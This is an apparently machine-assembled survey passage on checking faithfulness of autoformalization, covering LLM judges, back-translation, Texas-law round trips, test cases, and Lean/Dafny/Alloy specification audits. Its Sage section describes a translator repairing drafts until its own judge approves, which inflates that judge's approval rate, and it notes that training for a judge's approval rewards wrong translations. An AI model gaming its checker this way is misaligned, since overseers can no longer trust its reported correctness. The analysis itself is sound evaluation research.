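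Judges do worse on less familiar mathematics. Patel and colleagues labeled 200 formalizations of graduate-level statements and definitions by hand. The larger version of CriticLean had been right 83% and 86% of the time on two older tests, but on these it was right on 75% of the statements and 80% of the definitions. The smaller version was right on 56% of the statements, close to chance. GPT-5.2 was right on 80% of the statements and 86% of the definitions when its prompt included examples from the same textbooks. CriticLean also produced the MathAtlas scores in the table, so those percentages are rough.

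Testing a judge on artificial errors can overstate its accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained and tested FormalRx on errors that another model had deliberately inserted. Its verdicts were right 83% of the time, but rejecting every statement would have been right 75% of the time because most contained an error. On ConsistencyCheck, which includes mistakes that experts found in existing benchmarks, FormalRx was right 70% of the time, while approving everything would have been right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for the task, reached 84% on ConsistencyCheck.

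A judge can also reach the right verdict without finding everything that is wrong. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating FaithAlign's 460 items with 4,982 links. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, gave the right overall verdict 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34% of the faulty statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When it missed a defect, it had usually not linked the relevant phrases at all. Finding one defect is enough to discard a statement, but if someone uses the judge's list to repair it, the repaired version will often still be wrong.

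### Rejections of better translators

The last two models Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were released after GPT-5.2, the judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements each model wrote without tools, compared with 21% of its own single attempts under the same rule. It rejected 54 of the two models' statements that compiled. Two newer models, one with access to Lean, reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as mistranslations.

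Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it helped grade its own work. The review also missed about one in six errors in statements that people had already labeled. Still, the judge, GPT-5.2, clearly made some mistakes. In nine cases it accepted one model's statement and rejected the other's, although the two could be proved equivalent in Lean. In one of these pairs, it gave identical statements grades of 10 and 2.

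A short calculation shows why rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are unfaithful. Let f be the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly approves. The fraction of rejections that are real errors is:

```
e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all statements are wrong, 79% of the statements it rejects are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that figure falls to 8%, because nearly all the statements are faithful and the judge still rejects a tenth of those.

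Approvals become more reliable, since the fraction of approved statements that are wrong, em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)), falls from 4.5% to 0.1% in the same example. This assumes that m stays the same, which is doubtful, because the few mistakes a strong translator still makes are probably ones another model is likely to miss. Nobody has measured m for the two newest translators. The review found errors in 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling statements and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but it covered only rejected statements, so the true rates could be higher. Both models may also have seen these textbooks in training.

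Some rejections came from mistakes in the textbooks. One exercise contains the claim that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is a Hausdorff space, a space in which any two points can be separated. The condition should be on Y. Both models copied the mistake, and GPT-5.2 gave one translation 4 and the other 10. In other cases it rejected a translation that corrected a false statement and accepted one that kept the mistake. A judge's prompt needs to specify whether to compare the formula with the text or with what the author probably meant, and the prompt in this study did not.

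### When an approval is good evidence

An approval is good evidence only if the judge knows what the terms in the formal library mean. In one of the agent's statements, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement is false in Mathlib, although it looks right, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave the statement 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human scores were 10, 5 and 2.

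In another case, a formal theorem about infinite series used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires the series to converge absolutely. The textbook did not assume absolute convergence, so the formal theorem was too weak. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted it.

Showing the judge the definitions changed almost nothing when Zhang and colleagues tried it on 74 rejected statements that people had labeled. GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of the 16 faithful statements with and without the definitions. This suggests that the judge's wrongful rejections have some cause other than missing definitions. The experiment included only statements that the judges had already rejected, so it does not show whether definitions would help a judge catch errors like the one with `HasSum`.

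The judge must also know the conventions that the author left unstated, or notice that it does not know them. FaithAlign has a companion set of 146 items without the surrounding text. In 85 of them, the missing text determines whether the formal statement is faithful, so the correct response is that the question cannot be decided. GPT-6 Astra usually did not notice that a convention was missing. It gave the correct response 28% of the time, and called 46% of the statements unfaithful and 26% faithful. But it could apply either convention once it was stated. When Feng, Mao and colleagues supplied a context for each reading, the model judged both versions correctly in 97% of cases.

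Finally, an approval means less if the translator has been optimized to get it. Sage shows this on the 300 competition problems, this time with solutions supplied. When Sage repaired drafts using only Lean's error messages, its own judge accepted 74.7% of the results and the outside judge accepted 75.0%. When Sage also repaired drafts until its own judge approved, that judge's acceptance rate rose 19 points to 93.7%, but the outside judge's rose only about 2 points to 77.3%.

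Some of the difference may be real improvement that the outside judge failed to recognize. But each new draft is also another chance for the first judge to approve a wrong translation, and the system stops at the first approval. The same model wrote and judged the drafts, so the judge probably shared some of the translator's misunderstandings. On 45 drafts chosen to include many hidden errors, Sage's judge agreed with three human annotators 71% of the time. Training a translator to earn a judge's approval would also reward wrong translations that the judge approves, and CriticLean built its critic for this kind of training. The final check should therefore come from a judge that was not used in producing the translation.

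### What a judge can see in the crossing rule

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics in Lean, so what follows about the crossing rule is a prediction.

A judge should easily detect that "stay stopped" is missing, because those words have no counterpart in the formula. It should also detect the impossible condition, `v < 0`, because the sentence does not mention speed, but it might accept the condition as a clumsy way to limit the rule to moving vehicles.

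The missing "always" is harder to catch by matching phrases because the English sentence does not contain the word. A judge could link every phrase to some part of the formula and still miss the error. Catching it requires the knowledge that a temporal formula without this operator applies only to the first moment of a trace, which a capable model probably has.

The formula in which the duty lapses early fits one fair reading of the sentence, so a judge should answer that the sentence is ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra's results on the items without context suggest that a judge will usually pick one reading instead, and if it picks the wrong one, it will approve the formula.

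A judge cannot identify a faulty detector, because the sentence and formula it is given are the same whether or not the detector works.

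## Translating the formula back into ordinary language

A judge that compares English with Lean has to understand both. If a program first translates the formula back into English, the comparison becomes easier, and people who cannot read formulas can take part. This is back-translation, which some researchers call informalization. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried it with Codex, an early OpenAI model, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, where they also had language models formalize competition problems. They hoped to get readable text and more training data. Later researchers used back-translation to check a formula's meaning.

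### Three ways to use a back-translation

In the simplest check, a person reads the back-translation and decides whether it is what they want. Alternatively, a model can compare the back-translation with the source text. The most elaborate check is a round trip. A model formalizes the back-translation without seeing the source text, and a solver tests whether the new formula is equivalent to the original. Researchers also use round trips as a baseline for checking program specifications.

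These checks can give opposite results for the same fault. Suppose a translator drops "stay stopped until the crossing is clear" from the crossing rule and writes:

```
always (p → eventually within 3 s s)
```

An accurate back-translation would be "Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the vehicle must be stopped at some moment within the next 3 seconds." The author of the rule may notice that this lets a vehicle stop briefly and drive on. But a missing clause is easy to overlook, especially for someone who reads the back-translation without the original beside it. A model that compares the two texts should be more likely to catch the omission, because nothing in the back-translation corresponds to "stay stopped until the crossing is clear."

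The round trip does not catch the missing clause. The back-translation also lacks the clause, so the model that formalizes it writes the same formula again. The solver finds the two formulas equivalent and the check passes, although no step has compared the formula with the source text.

If the translations into ordinary language and back into a formula are both accurate, the second formula is equivalent to the first, no matter how badly the first matches the source. A failed round trip therefore shows only that the meaning changed after the model wrote the first formula, or that the ordinary-language version has more than one reading.

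The round trip catches the dropped clause only if the back-translator makes a mistake. A model that knows what such rules usually require might add the clause back, writing "the vehicle must stop within 3 seconds and wait". The second formula would then include the clause, and the solver would report a difference. But the same mistake would hide the fault from a person or model that reads the English.

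### English that hides the fault

Wu and colleagues gave Codex 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions that an expert had chosen from Isabelle, an older proof assistant. Codex turned 36 into coherent English, and 29 of the 38 (76%) were more or less correct. The success rate for translating English into formal statements was 25%, so the researchers concluded that models are better at back-translation. But the two tests used different material, and the researchers marked the back-translations more leniently, forgiving mistakes that a reader could correct from context.

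In one such case, Codex's English translation included the assumption that two points lay in the same connected part of the plane, which is true of any two points. It should have said the plane with a curve removed, but the markers accepted the sentence because a reader could work this out from the context. But someone checking a formula who fills in a missing condition this way will approve a formula that lacks it.

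Codex also left out the central limit theorem's assumption that the random variables all have the same distribution. An omission like this wastes time by making a correct formula look wrong. The opposite mistake, in which the English includes an assumption that the formula lacks, is worse because it hides an error in the formula.

A back-translation can be accurate but too vague to reveal a fault. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, describe an example from Monty, their tool for translating requirements on Java programs. The requirement was that after a program inserts an element at a valid position in a list, that position holds the inserted element. One candidate formula compared the two values with a method that crashes if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. In the back-translation, the element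 at that position "equals the inserted element", which fits both the faulty formula and a correct one. The model that compared the back-translation with the requirement gave it a perfect score. Monty caught the fault only by running the formula on automatically generated inputs.

Liu and colleagues first used a model to judge whether the two English texts were equivalent, but models flagged harmless differences in wording. Monty now checks whether every clause of the source text appears in the back-translation and vice versa. A model scores the match eight times on a scale from −1 to 1, and Monty discards the formula if the average is below 0.6. In the list example, this check eliminated a candidate that did not cover insertion at the end of the list.

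On 416 requirements, Monty raised the share of returned formulas that were right from 85% to 93% with the open model GPT-oss, and from 75% to 92% with the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder. Much of this improvement came from other parts of the system, such as program tests and a simulated user. The formulas that the clause comparison accepted by itself were right 88% of the time with GPT-oss and 80% with Qwen2.5-Coder, a few points above the models' first attempts.

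Back-translation adds a step at which a fault can disappear. Let h be the share of faults that the back-translation hides, and c the share of the remaining faults that the comparison misses. The share of all faults that get through is:

```
h + (1 − h)c
```

If the back-translation hides 10% of faults and the comparison misses 20% of the rest, 28% of faults go undetected. A judge that reads the formula directly and misses 25% would do better. In *KELPS*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) rejected back-translation because they observed that it lost meaning and added measurement error. They had a model grade the formula itself instead.

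*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compared back-translation with direct judging by a model on Lean statements with planted faults. With both methods set to wrongly reject 3% of faithful statements, back-translation followed by comparison caught 59% of the faults, while direct judging caught 63% at half the cost. Both did worst on faults involving mathematical types, catching 40% and 42%. The paper's counts of test items do not add up to its stated total, so the four-point gap means little, but back-translation showed no visible benefit over direct judging.

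### Keeping the requirement from the back-translator

A model that has already read the requirement may describe the formula it expects instead of the one it was given. Liu and colleagues found a related bias when models translate English into formal assertions. They asked models to formalize 66 deliberately wrong or misleading requirements. GPT-oss got 55% right on its first attempt, compared with 85% for ordinary requirements, and Qwen2.5-Coder got 17%, compared with 75%. Models tended to write assertions that looked valid for the program, even when the English asked for something else. Models that translate formulas back into English probably have a similar tendency.

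The obvious remedy is to keep the requirement out of the back-translator's prompt. In February 2026 Midspiral, which develops tools for verified programming, released claimcheck, which does this for Dafny. fernanda (2026) explained in *New open tool* that claimcheck is meant to narrow the gap between what a proof guarantees and what its author wanted to guarantee. One model translates Dafny lemmas into English without seeing the requirements they are supposed to express. Another compares each translation with its requirement and either confirms or disputes the match.

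Socket's *claimcheck*, the tool's page on a site for software packages, reports a test of three versions on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, eight of which were deliberately wrong. The version with separate models was right 96% of the time over three runs. A version that gave both tasks to one model in a single prompt was right 86% of the time, and one that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was right 69% of the time. The page says that hiding the requirement keeps it from biasing the translation, and that Claude Code's general-purpose instructions and lack of structured output also hurt its accuracy.

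This is suggestive, but the versions also differed in their models and prompts, and the latter two ran only once. Approving every pair would have been right 78% of the time. The separated version made four mistakes in 108 judgments. If it approved a wrong lemma in all four cases, it missed one in six of the wrong lemmas.

Even when the requirement is hidden, a model translating the formula back into ordinary language can guess it from a descriptive name before looking at the formula. In one example, a lemma about a counter is called `CounterNonNegative`. Replacing such names with neutral ones would help, although the model still needs to know what the variables stand for.

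The comparison can also fail when the back-translation is accurate. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* describes a later version of the tool, which checks plain-English promises attached to program functions. Its example of a faithful promise is that the function `clamp` "clamps x into the inclusive range" between two bounds. Programmers understand this to mean that the function returns x if x is within the range and the nearer bound otherwise. But the formula shown requires only that the result lie within the range, so a function that always returned the lower bound would satisfy it. Evidently even a person can mistake a formula this weak for a match to the promise.

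Hiding the crossing rule from the back-translator should help most with the rule's impossible condition, `v < 0`. A back-translator that has not read the rule will probably write "if the vehicle's speed is below zero", which looks absurd to anyone. One that has read it might assume the condition is a clumsy way to say that the vehicle is moving, and write that instead.

### Round trips on Texas law

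*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) reports tests of round trips on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated the rules into logic, back into English and into logic again. Every prompt included a fixed vocabulary for the subject, with terms such as `speed` and `on_roadway`, so that the solver could compare the formulas. Each translation was a separate call to the model, with no memory of the others.

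Without repair, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the subject and model. When a rule failed, the system asked a model which of the three translations had first lost meaning. It then redid that translation and any that followed it, up to three times. In the table of results, "drift" is the share of rules for which a small language model classified the source text and the back-translation as contradictory or unrelated.

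| Rules and translator | Pass before repair | Pass after repair | Drift, passing rules | Drift, failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 with Claude diagnosing | 61.3% | 90.7% | 12.5% | 35.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
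| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 with Claude diagnosing | 67.1% | 94.7% | 19.4% | 75.0% (3 of 4 rules) |

Two complete reruns gave similar pass rates after repair, but the diagnosis was much less stable. When prompted to examine the translations in order, GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first one for 84% of the failed traffic rules, compared with 9% when prompted to consider all three together. Using Claude for the diagnosis raised the pass rates to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

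But a higher pass rate need not mean better formulas. Claude identified the first translation as the error in only 25% of repair rounds on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules. In the other rounds, the system changed the back-translation or the second formula and left the first formula, the one an engineer would use, unchanged. When each model did its own diagnosis, repair raised the number of passes from 258 to 378 out of 453. The number of drifting rules across both groups fell only from 86 to 80, so repair mostly made the translations agree with one another without bringing them much closer to the law.

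Amrollahi and colleagues argue that passing predicts faithfulness, because failing rules drift more often. Across all the repair methods they tried, 29% of failing rules drifted, compared with 16% of passing ones. Before repair, the figures were already 24% and 15%, so the gap did not arise because repair left the hardest rules unsolved.

Their choice of measure exaggerates the gap. Their classifier had six categories, and they counted only "contradiction" and "unrelated" as drift because only those two were clearly more common among failing rules. They had a good reason to exclude "strengthened", since the classifier often mistook wordy back-translations for stricter rules. But a dropped clause should usually appear as "weakened", meaning that the back-translation requires less than the source. That category was about equally common in both groups (10.7% of passing rules and 9.7% of failing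 ones), as one would expect if round trips do not detect omissions.

One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, also compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules by hand, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault, meaning an error such as a wrong bound or a missing qualifier. Of the 11 that failed, 3 had minor faults and 8 were faithful, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms.

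The sample is too small to show that passing predicts faithfulness. If the four faults were distributed at random among the 25 rules, at least three would be among the 11 failing rules about one time in five. But the sample suggests that the 16% drift among passing rules overstates how many of their formulas are wrong, since only one of the 14 passing rules had a fault. The reader and the system's diagnosis identified the same faulty translation in 7 of the 11 failures.

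Some connection between passing and faithfulness is plausible, because a sentence that is hard to translate may cause trouble at every step. None of the repair methods could fix 26 of the rules, and these showed four recurring problems:

- The vocabulary lacked a term that the rule needed, so the two formulas used different substitutes.
- The rule combined several conditions, and the two formulas grouped its "and"s and "or"s differently.
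- The rule suspended a duty in some circumstances, but the back-translation restated the exception as a positive rule and the second formula reversed its meaning.
- The rule contained a number that depended on something else, such as a limit that varies with the type of vehicle, and the translations lost the dependency.

Even if the first formula is right, an engineer can use this kind of failure to find a sentence that people could easily misread or a vocabulary that needs another term.

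### When both formulas are wrong in the same way

The dropped clause in the crossing rule is an example of what Amrollahi and colleagues call a fixed point, where repeating the process keeps producing the same wrong formula. They acknowledge that their solver cannot detect this, and they warn that even formulas that pass should not be used in safety-critical systems without review by an independent expert.

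A comparison with the source text can catch a fault like this, because the back-translation lacks the clause. It fails if the model makes opposite mistakes in the two directions that cancel out. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a temporal formula applies at every moment even without "always". Given the crossing rule, it writes:

```
p → eventually within 3 s (s and (s weak-until not p))
```

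This formula applies only at the first moment of a trace, but when the same model translates it back, it writes "Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the vehicle must stop within 3 seconds and stay stopped until the crossing is clear." A person or model comparing this with the source text will find nothing wrong. A round-trip check will also pass, because the model will write the same formula again. Hiding the requirement from the back-translator doesn't help, because the mistake comes from misinterpreting the logic. A different model might not make the same mistake, but the Texas study does not test this, since it used a second model only for diagnosis.

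### Back-translation by fixed rules

Translation rules that people write and inspect stay the same from one formula to the next, so the translation does not depend on what a model predicts the formula will say. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a system that uses such rules for mathematics. It works from Dedukti, a small logical language into which other programs can convert statements from Lean and two other proof assistants. Informath turns a Dedukti statement into a tree that represents the structure of a sentence, and a grammar turns the tree into English, French, German or Swedish. For example, it produces a short theorem in plain English stating that if the integers a and c are both odd, then ab + bc is even for every integer b.

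To add a new mathematical term, a user enters it in a table along with one or more phrases for it. An entry for divisibility looks like this:

```
Div : "#1 divides #2" | "#2 is divisible by #1"
```

The numbers refer to the two arguments of the formal term. Swapping them would reverse the meaning of every sentence about divisibility, so a person has to check the table. Ranta suggests that a language model could draft it. A table has a limited number of entries to check, whereas a model that translates each formula afresh can make a new mistake every time.

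Even correct rules can produce ambiguous English. When Ranta asked people about "every number is not even", some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that no number is. Informath avoids such sentences. For the first meaning it writes "it is not the case that every number is even", which is clumsier but clear. It ranks alternative phrasings by length, simplicity and the number of ways to parse them.

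Informath can express any Dedukti statement, but the English is not always natural. Statements converted from Lean and similar systems often become very long, because the conversion adds details that the original leaves implicit. For one project on advanced mathematics, the code was rewritten in Dedukti by hand. Informath's most substantial examples so far are undergraduate mathematics written directly in Dedukti, and its treatment of proofs is unfinished.

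A word table can also hide the pitfalls that mislead language models. If the entry for Lean's `sInf` were "the smallest element of", the faulty textbook example would translate into ordinary English, with no hint that Lean uses 0 when the set is empty. A careful entry would mention the exception, but the translation would then repeat it wherever the term appears. Whoever writes the table therefore needs to know the library as well as any judge does.

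Temporal logic would suit this method well because it has only a few operators. The rules could turn "always" into "at every moment" and begin any formula without a temporal operator with "at the start". They would then translate the formula that lacks "always" as "At the start, if a pedestrian is on the crossing, ...", and most readers would see the mistake. The translation would not reveal the faulty detector, which a judge also misses.

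## Test cases, counterexamples and checks for empty statements

Tests compare behavior, whereas a judge or a back-translation compares wording. The tester picks a case, decides whether the requirement's author would accept it, and has a computer check whether it satisfies the formula. The computer's check is usually reliable, because a trace, or an input paired with an output, either satisfies a formula or does not. If the two verdicts differ, either the formula or the expected verdict is wrong. If they agree on every case tried, the formula may still be wrong about other cases.

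### Cases to accept and cases to reject

A formula is too strong if it rejects a case it should accept, and too weak if it accepts a case it should reject. All four altered formulas for the crossing rule are too weak, so only vehicles that break the rule can expose them. The table gives traces of two such vehicles, recorded once a second.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
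| Creeping vehicle: pedestrian on crossing (p) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Creeping vehicle: stopped (s) | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Vehicle that never brakes: pedestrian on crossing (p) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Vehicle that never brakes: stopped (s) | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The formula that lacks "stay stopped" accepts the creeping vehicle's trace, because the vehicle pauses within three seconds of every moment at which the pedestrian is on the crossing. The intended formula rejects the trace, because none of the pauses in the first three seconds lasts until the crossing is clear. The vehicle that never brakes reveals the error in the formula that lacks "always". That formula accepts the trace because it applies only to second 0, when the crossing is still empty.

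Each trace exposes only one of the two faults. The formula without "always" correctly rejects the creeping vehicle because the pedestrian is on the crossing from second 0. It gives the same verdict as the intended formula on every trace that starts with a pedestrian on the crossing and ends before another arrives. A tester who starts each recording when somebody steps out and stops it when that person has crossed will therefore never find the missing "always".

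Shortening the pedestrian's walk to two seconds in the trace without braking reveals the requirement that ends too early. The impossible condition, `v < 0`, is the easiest fault to catch because it makes the formula accept every trace, so any bad trace reveals it. None of these tests catches the faulty detector, because the value of p in the trace is already wrong. Finding this fault requires recordings of real drives that show the street itself.

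To test a program specification, a tester can introduce errors into a correct program. A good specification should reject nearly all of the resulting variants, called mutants. *MutDafny* (2025) inserts an error into a Dafny program that returns the elements common to two arrays. Dafny still verifies the program, because the postcondition allows the result to omit some common elements. Changing "implies" to "if and only if" fixes the postcondition. Researchers also use mutants to score methods that combine several formalizations by voting.

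### Testing a formula without running a program

Many specifications cannot run as code. A condition on every integer would take forever to check one value at a time, and some conditions mention variables that exist only for the sake of a proof. In an earlier paper than the one on intent formalization, Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, replaces the run with a question for a solver:

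```
{true}  x := input;  y := output  {postcondition(x, y)}
```

The line is a claim that the postcondition is true when x holds the given input and y holds the given output. The check doesn't use the program, because the expected answer takes its place. To test whether the postcondition rejects enough, Lahiri alters the output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element from a list, and repeats the check. The score is the share of altered outputs that the postcondition rejects.

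GPT-4's postcondition for finding the elements two arrays share has the same weakness. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it accepts the right answer, [4, 5], and rejects [6], but it also accepts the incomplete answers [4] and [5]. It scored 0.6, although the people who compiled the dataset had labeled it "strong".

Lahiri got the method to work on 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the human labels. At least two more "strong" specifications turned out to be too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. The specification required only that the output be at least as large as every difference, so a million would be a valid output for a list of small numbers.

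This method is weakened by the fact that a solver may fail to prove a true statement. To confirm that 97 is prime from the definition, it has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96, and it may stop without finding a proof. Lahiri counts any failure on an altered output as a rejection, because the solver has already completed the proof for the right answer and only one value has changed. That reasoning is plausible, but whenever it is wrong, a weak specification looks stronger than it is.

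*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by also trying to prove the opposite. Its example is a postcondition for sorting that only requires the output to be in ascending order. The verifier finds no proof that the postcondition rejects [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500], but it then finds a proof that the postcondition accepts the pair, which shows that the postcondition is too weak.

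The same kind of question can cover many cases at once. An engineer could ask a solver for any trace that satisfies the crossing formula and in which a pedestrian is on the crossing for at least four seconds and the vehicle never stops. If the solver reports that no such trace exists, the formula rules out every such case, no matter when the pedestrian steps out.

### Ten bugs in verified systems

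Goldweber and colleagues tried their tool, IronSpec, on 14 Dafny specifications. Eight contained artificial bugs. The other six came from open-source systems that their developers had already verified. IronSpec helped find ten bugs in these six, at least one in each system, and the developers confirmed all ten.

Half of the ten came from a check that needs no test cases. IronSpec flags a specification if its postconditions ignore the input or leave some of the output unconstrained. The sorting postcondition gets the most serious flag because it never mentions the input list, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

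One of the five bugs also raised that flag. The researchers found each of the other four within an hour by following up a milder warning. They confirmed the bugs by writing incorrect programs that still passed verification. In Amazon's encryption library, a program that "encrypts" every message as a single zero byte satisfied the specification for encryption. The library's real code appeared to be correct, but the proof did not guarantee this.

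IronSpec also mutates the specification rather than the program. It changes one operator, such as ≤ to <, and discards the result if it is vacuous or no stricter than the original. If the existing program still satisfies the changed version, the original permits something that the program never does, and a person has to decide whether the specification should permit it. Often it should, just as a rule can reasonably allow three seconds for stopping even if one vehicle always stops in two. If the program contains the same mistake as the specification, this check may miss it.

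The ten bugs are strong evidence that careful developers overlook weak specifications and that checks that take little effort find some of them. Nobody knows how many bugs there were in total, so we can't tell how many the checks missed. Random testing has had similar success with specifications written by language models. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *Proofs and Intuitions*, a blog on formal verification, report that it helped them find overly weak specifications in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code.

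### Where the right answers come from

People make mistakes in test cases too. In Lahiri's experiment, three specifications labeled "strong" failed because someone had miscopied the expected answers. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. An error like this does little harm, since the test and the specification disagree and someone will investigate. A wrong expected answer is dangerous when the specification contains the same mistake, because the test then passes.

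In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report how well tests supplied with programs check specifications written by language models. They gave models 110 Dafny programs with comments and tests, and asked for everything Dafny needs to verify them, including postconditions and preconditions (conditions on the input). When Dafny checks the test code, it ignores the body of the method under test and relies only on these conditions, so the tests check the specification rather than the program.

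Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed for 108 of the 110 programs within eight attempts. The researchers compared all 110 specifications with expert versions, using a failed draft for each of the two unsolved programs, and found that 106 were equivalent.

They also examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts. In seven, the program satisfied the model's postconditions, but the tests failed because those postconditions were too weak or missing. Verifying the program alone would not have caught these errors. One of the seven involved a method that searches an array for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. The postcondition also allowed every number below −1.

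The four specifications that differed from the expert versions passed the ordinary tests. One of them, for the same search method, required the first position of the value, although the comment allows any position. For the value 3 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3], the ordinary test checks that the answer is 0 or 3, which the stricter postcondition guarantees. To catch such errors, Faria and colleagues added statements that Dafny should be unable to prove, such as "the answer is 0". Dafny can prove this statement from the stricter postcondition, which shows that the specification wrongly excludes the answer 3.

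The other three accepted inputs that the comment rules out, such as an empty array. All four specifications matched the code's behavior, so where the code and the comment differed, the models had apparently described the code. Claude corrected all four once it got the results of the extra tests.

The programs were short, and the models had access to the tests while writing the specifications. A translator with access to the tests can repair a formula until it passes them, much as Sage repaired drafts until its own judge approved them. Tests withheld from the translator are therefore better evidence.

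Monty, the tool for Java assertions, tests candidate formulas by running the program itself. Liu and colleagues evaluated it on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. A generator creates random inputs, runs the method on them and records whether a formula crashes, holds every time or fails at least once. A crash clearly indicates a problem, but a formula that holds every time may only describe what the code happens to do. If the code has a bug, the correct formula should fail.

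Monty therefore keeps two candidates when it can: the best one that held on every run and the best one that failed on at least one. It then looks for a case on which they differ and asks the user about it. In the experiments, a program that had the correct formula stood in for the user.

With GPT-5.5, 96% of the formulas Monty's full pipeline returned for a sample of 96 ordinary requirements were right, up from 89% of the model's first attempts. When the researchers made the requirement wrong or misleading, 61% of the returned formulas were right with GPT-oss and 23% with Qwen2.5-Coder. On a small set where they broke the code instead, 70% were right with GPT-oss and 75% with Qwen2.5-Coder. Ordinary requirements describe code that already works, but people most need a formula when the code and the requirement might disagree.

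### Tests that share the translator's misreading

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) studied whether a language model can take over the tedious work of writing tests. They used Alloy, a language for describing how the parts of a system relate to each other, such as which students take which courses. For each of 43 requirements in English, they asked GPT-5 for three cases that should be accepted and three that should be rejected. The 258 tests cost $3.56 in total, and 247 of them (96%) were valid, meaning that they agreed with a hidden correct specification.

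To find out whether the tests detect real mistakes, the researchers used thousands of wrong specifications that people, many of them students, had written for the same requirements. With one test of each kind, the tests missed an average of 38% of the wrong specifications per requirement. With three of each kind they missed 10%, and with five they missed 6%. Even with five, the tests caught every wrong specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements in that comparison.

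A wrong specification can pass all of its test cases. For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", the most common mistake among the students writing specifications was to say that no professor is enrolled in any course. GPT-5 had written one case to accept, in which a student is enrolled, and one to reject, in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled. The wrong specification gets both right. A case with an enrolled professor who is also a student would have exposed the mistake, because the requirement allows it and the wrong specification does not.

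A larger set of tests solves that problem but does not help with a misreading. In three runs, GPT-5 wrote 14 tests that gave the wrong verdict for their own requirement, and 13 of them were cases to reject. Nine of these concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 made this mistake in all three runs, and many students had made it too.

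If GPT-5 had also written the specification, it would probably have misread the requirement the same way, and its tests would have passed. The 6% figure does not reflect this risk, because people wrote the faulty specifications and Cunha and Macedo counted only requirements for which all ten tests were valid. That rule probably excluded the requirements that GPT-5 misunderstood. If tests missed 6% of ordinary faults, and one fault in five were a misreading that the tests shared, about 25% of all faults would escape.

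The crossing rule has this kind of fault because its duty lapses early. If the model that wrote the formula also writes a test in which a pedestrian runs across in two seconds and the vehicle never brakes, it will probably mark the case as acceptable. A second model or a human tester helps only if they read the sentence differently, and the students' trouble with "colleagues" suggests that people often share a model's reading. The author could settle the question by saying whether that one trace is acceptable.

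### False and empty statements

Some checks need no expected answers, because hardly anyone intends to write a false theorem or a rule that can never apply. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote such checkers for Lean and ran them on five benchmarks that measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Several of the benchmarks exist in more than one version, so the audit covered about 10,000 statements in 13 overlapping collections.

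The most direct check is to look for a counterexample. One ProverBench problem concerns integers x and y with x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The problem is to prove that x + u√3, where u = y − 2x, must be a power of 2 + √3. The values x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy the equation and give u = 1, so x + u√3 equals √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct expression is u + x√3, which for these values equals 1, the zeroth power of 2 + √3.

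A counterexample shows that something is wrong without showing where. In this problem, the source text had swapped two variables. The Lean version added a second mistake by leaving out the definition of u, so u could be any integer.

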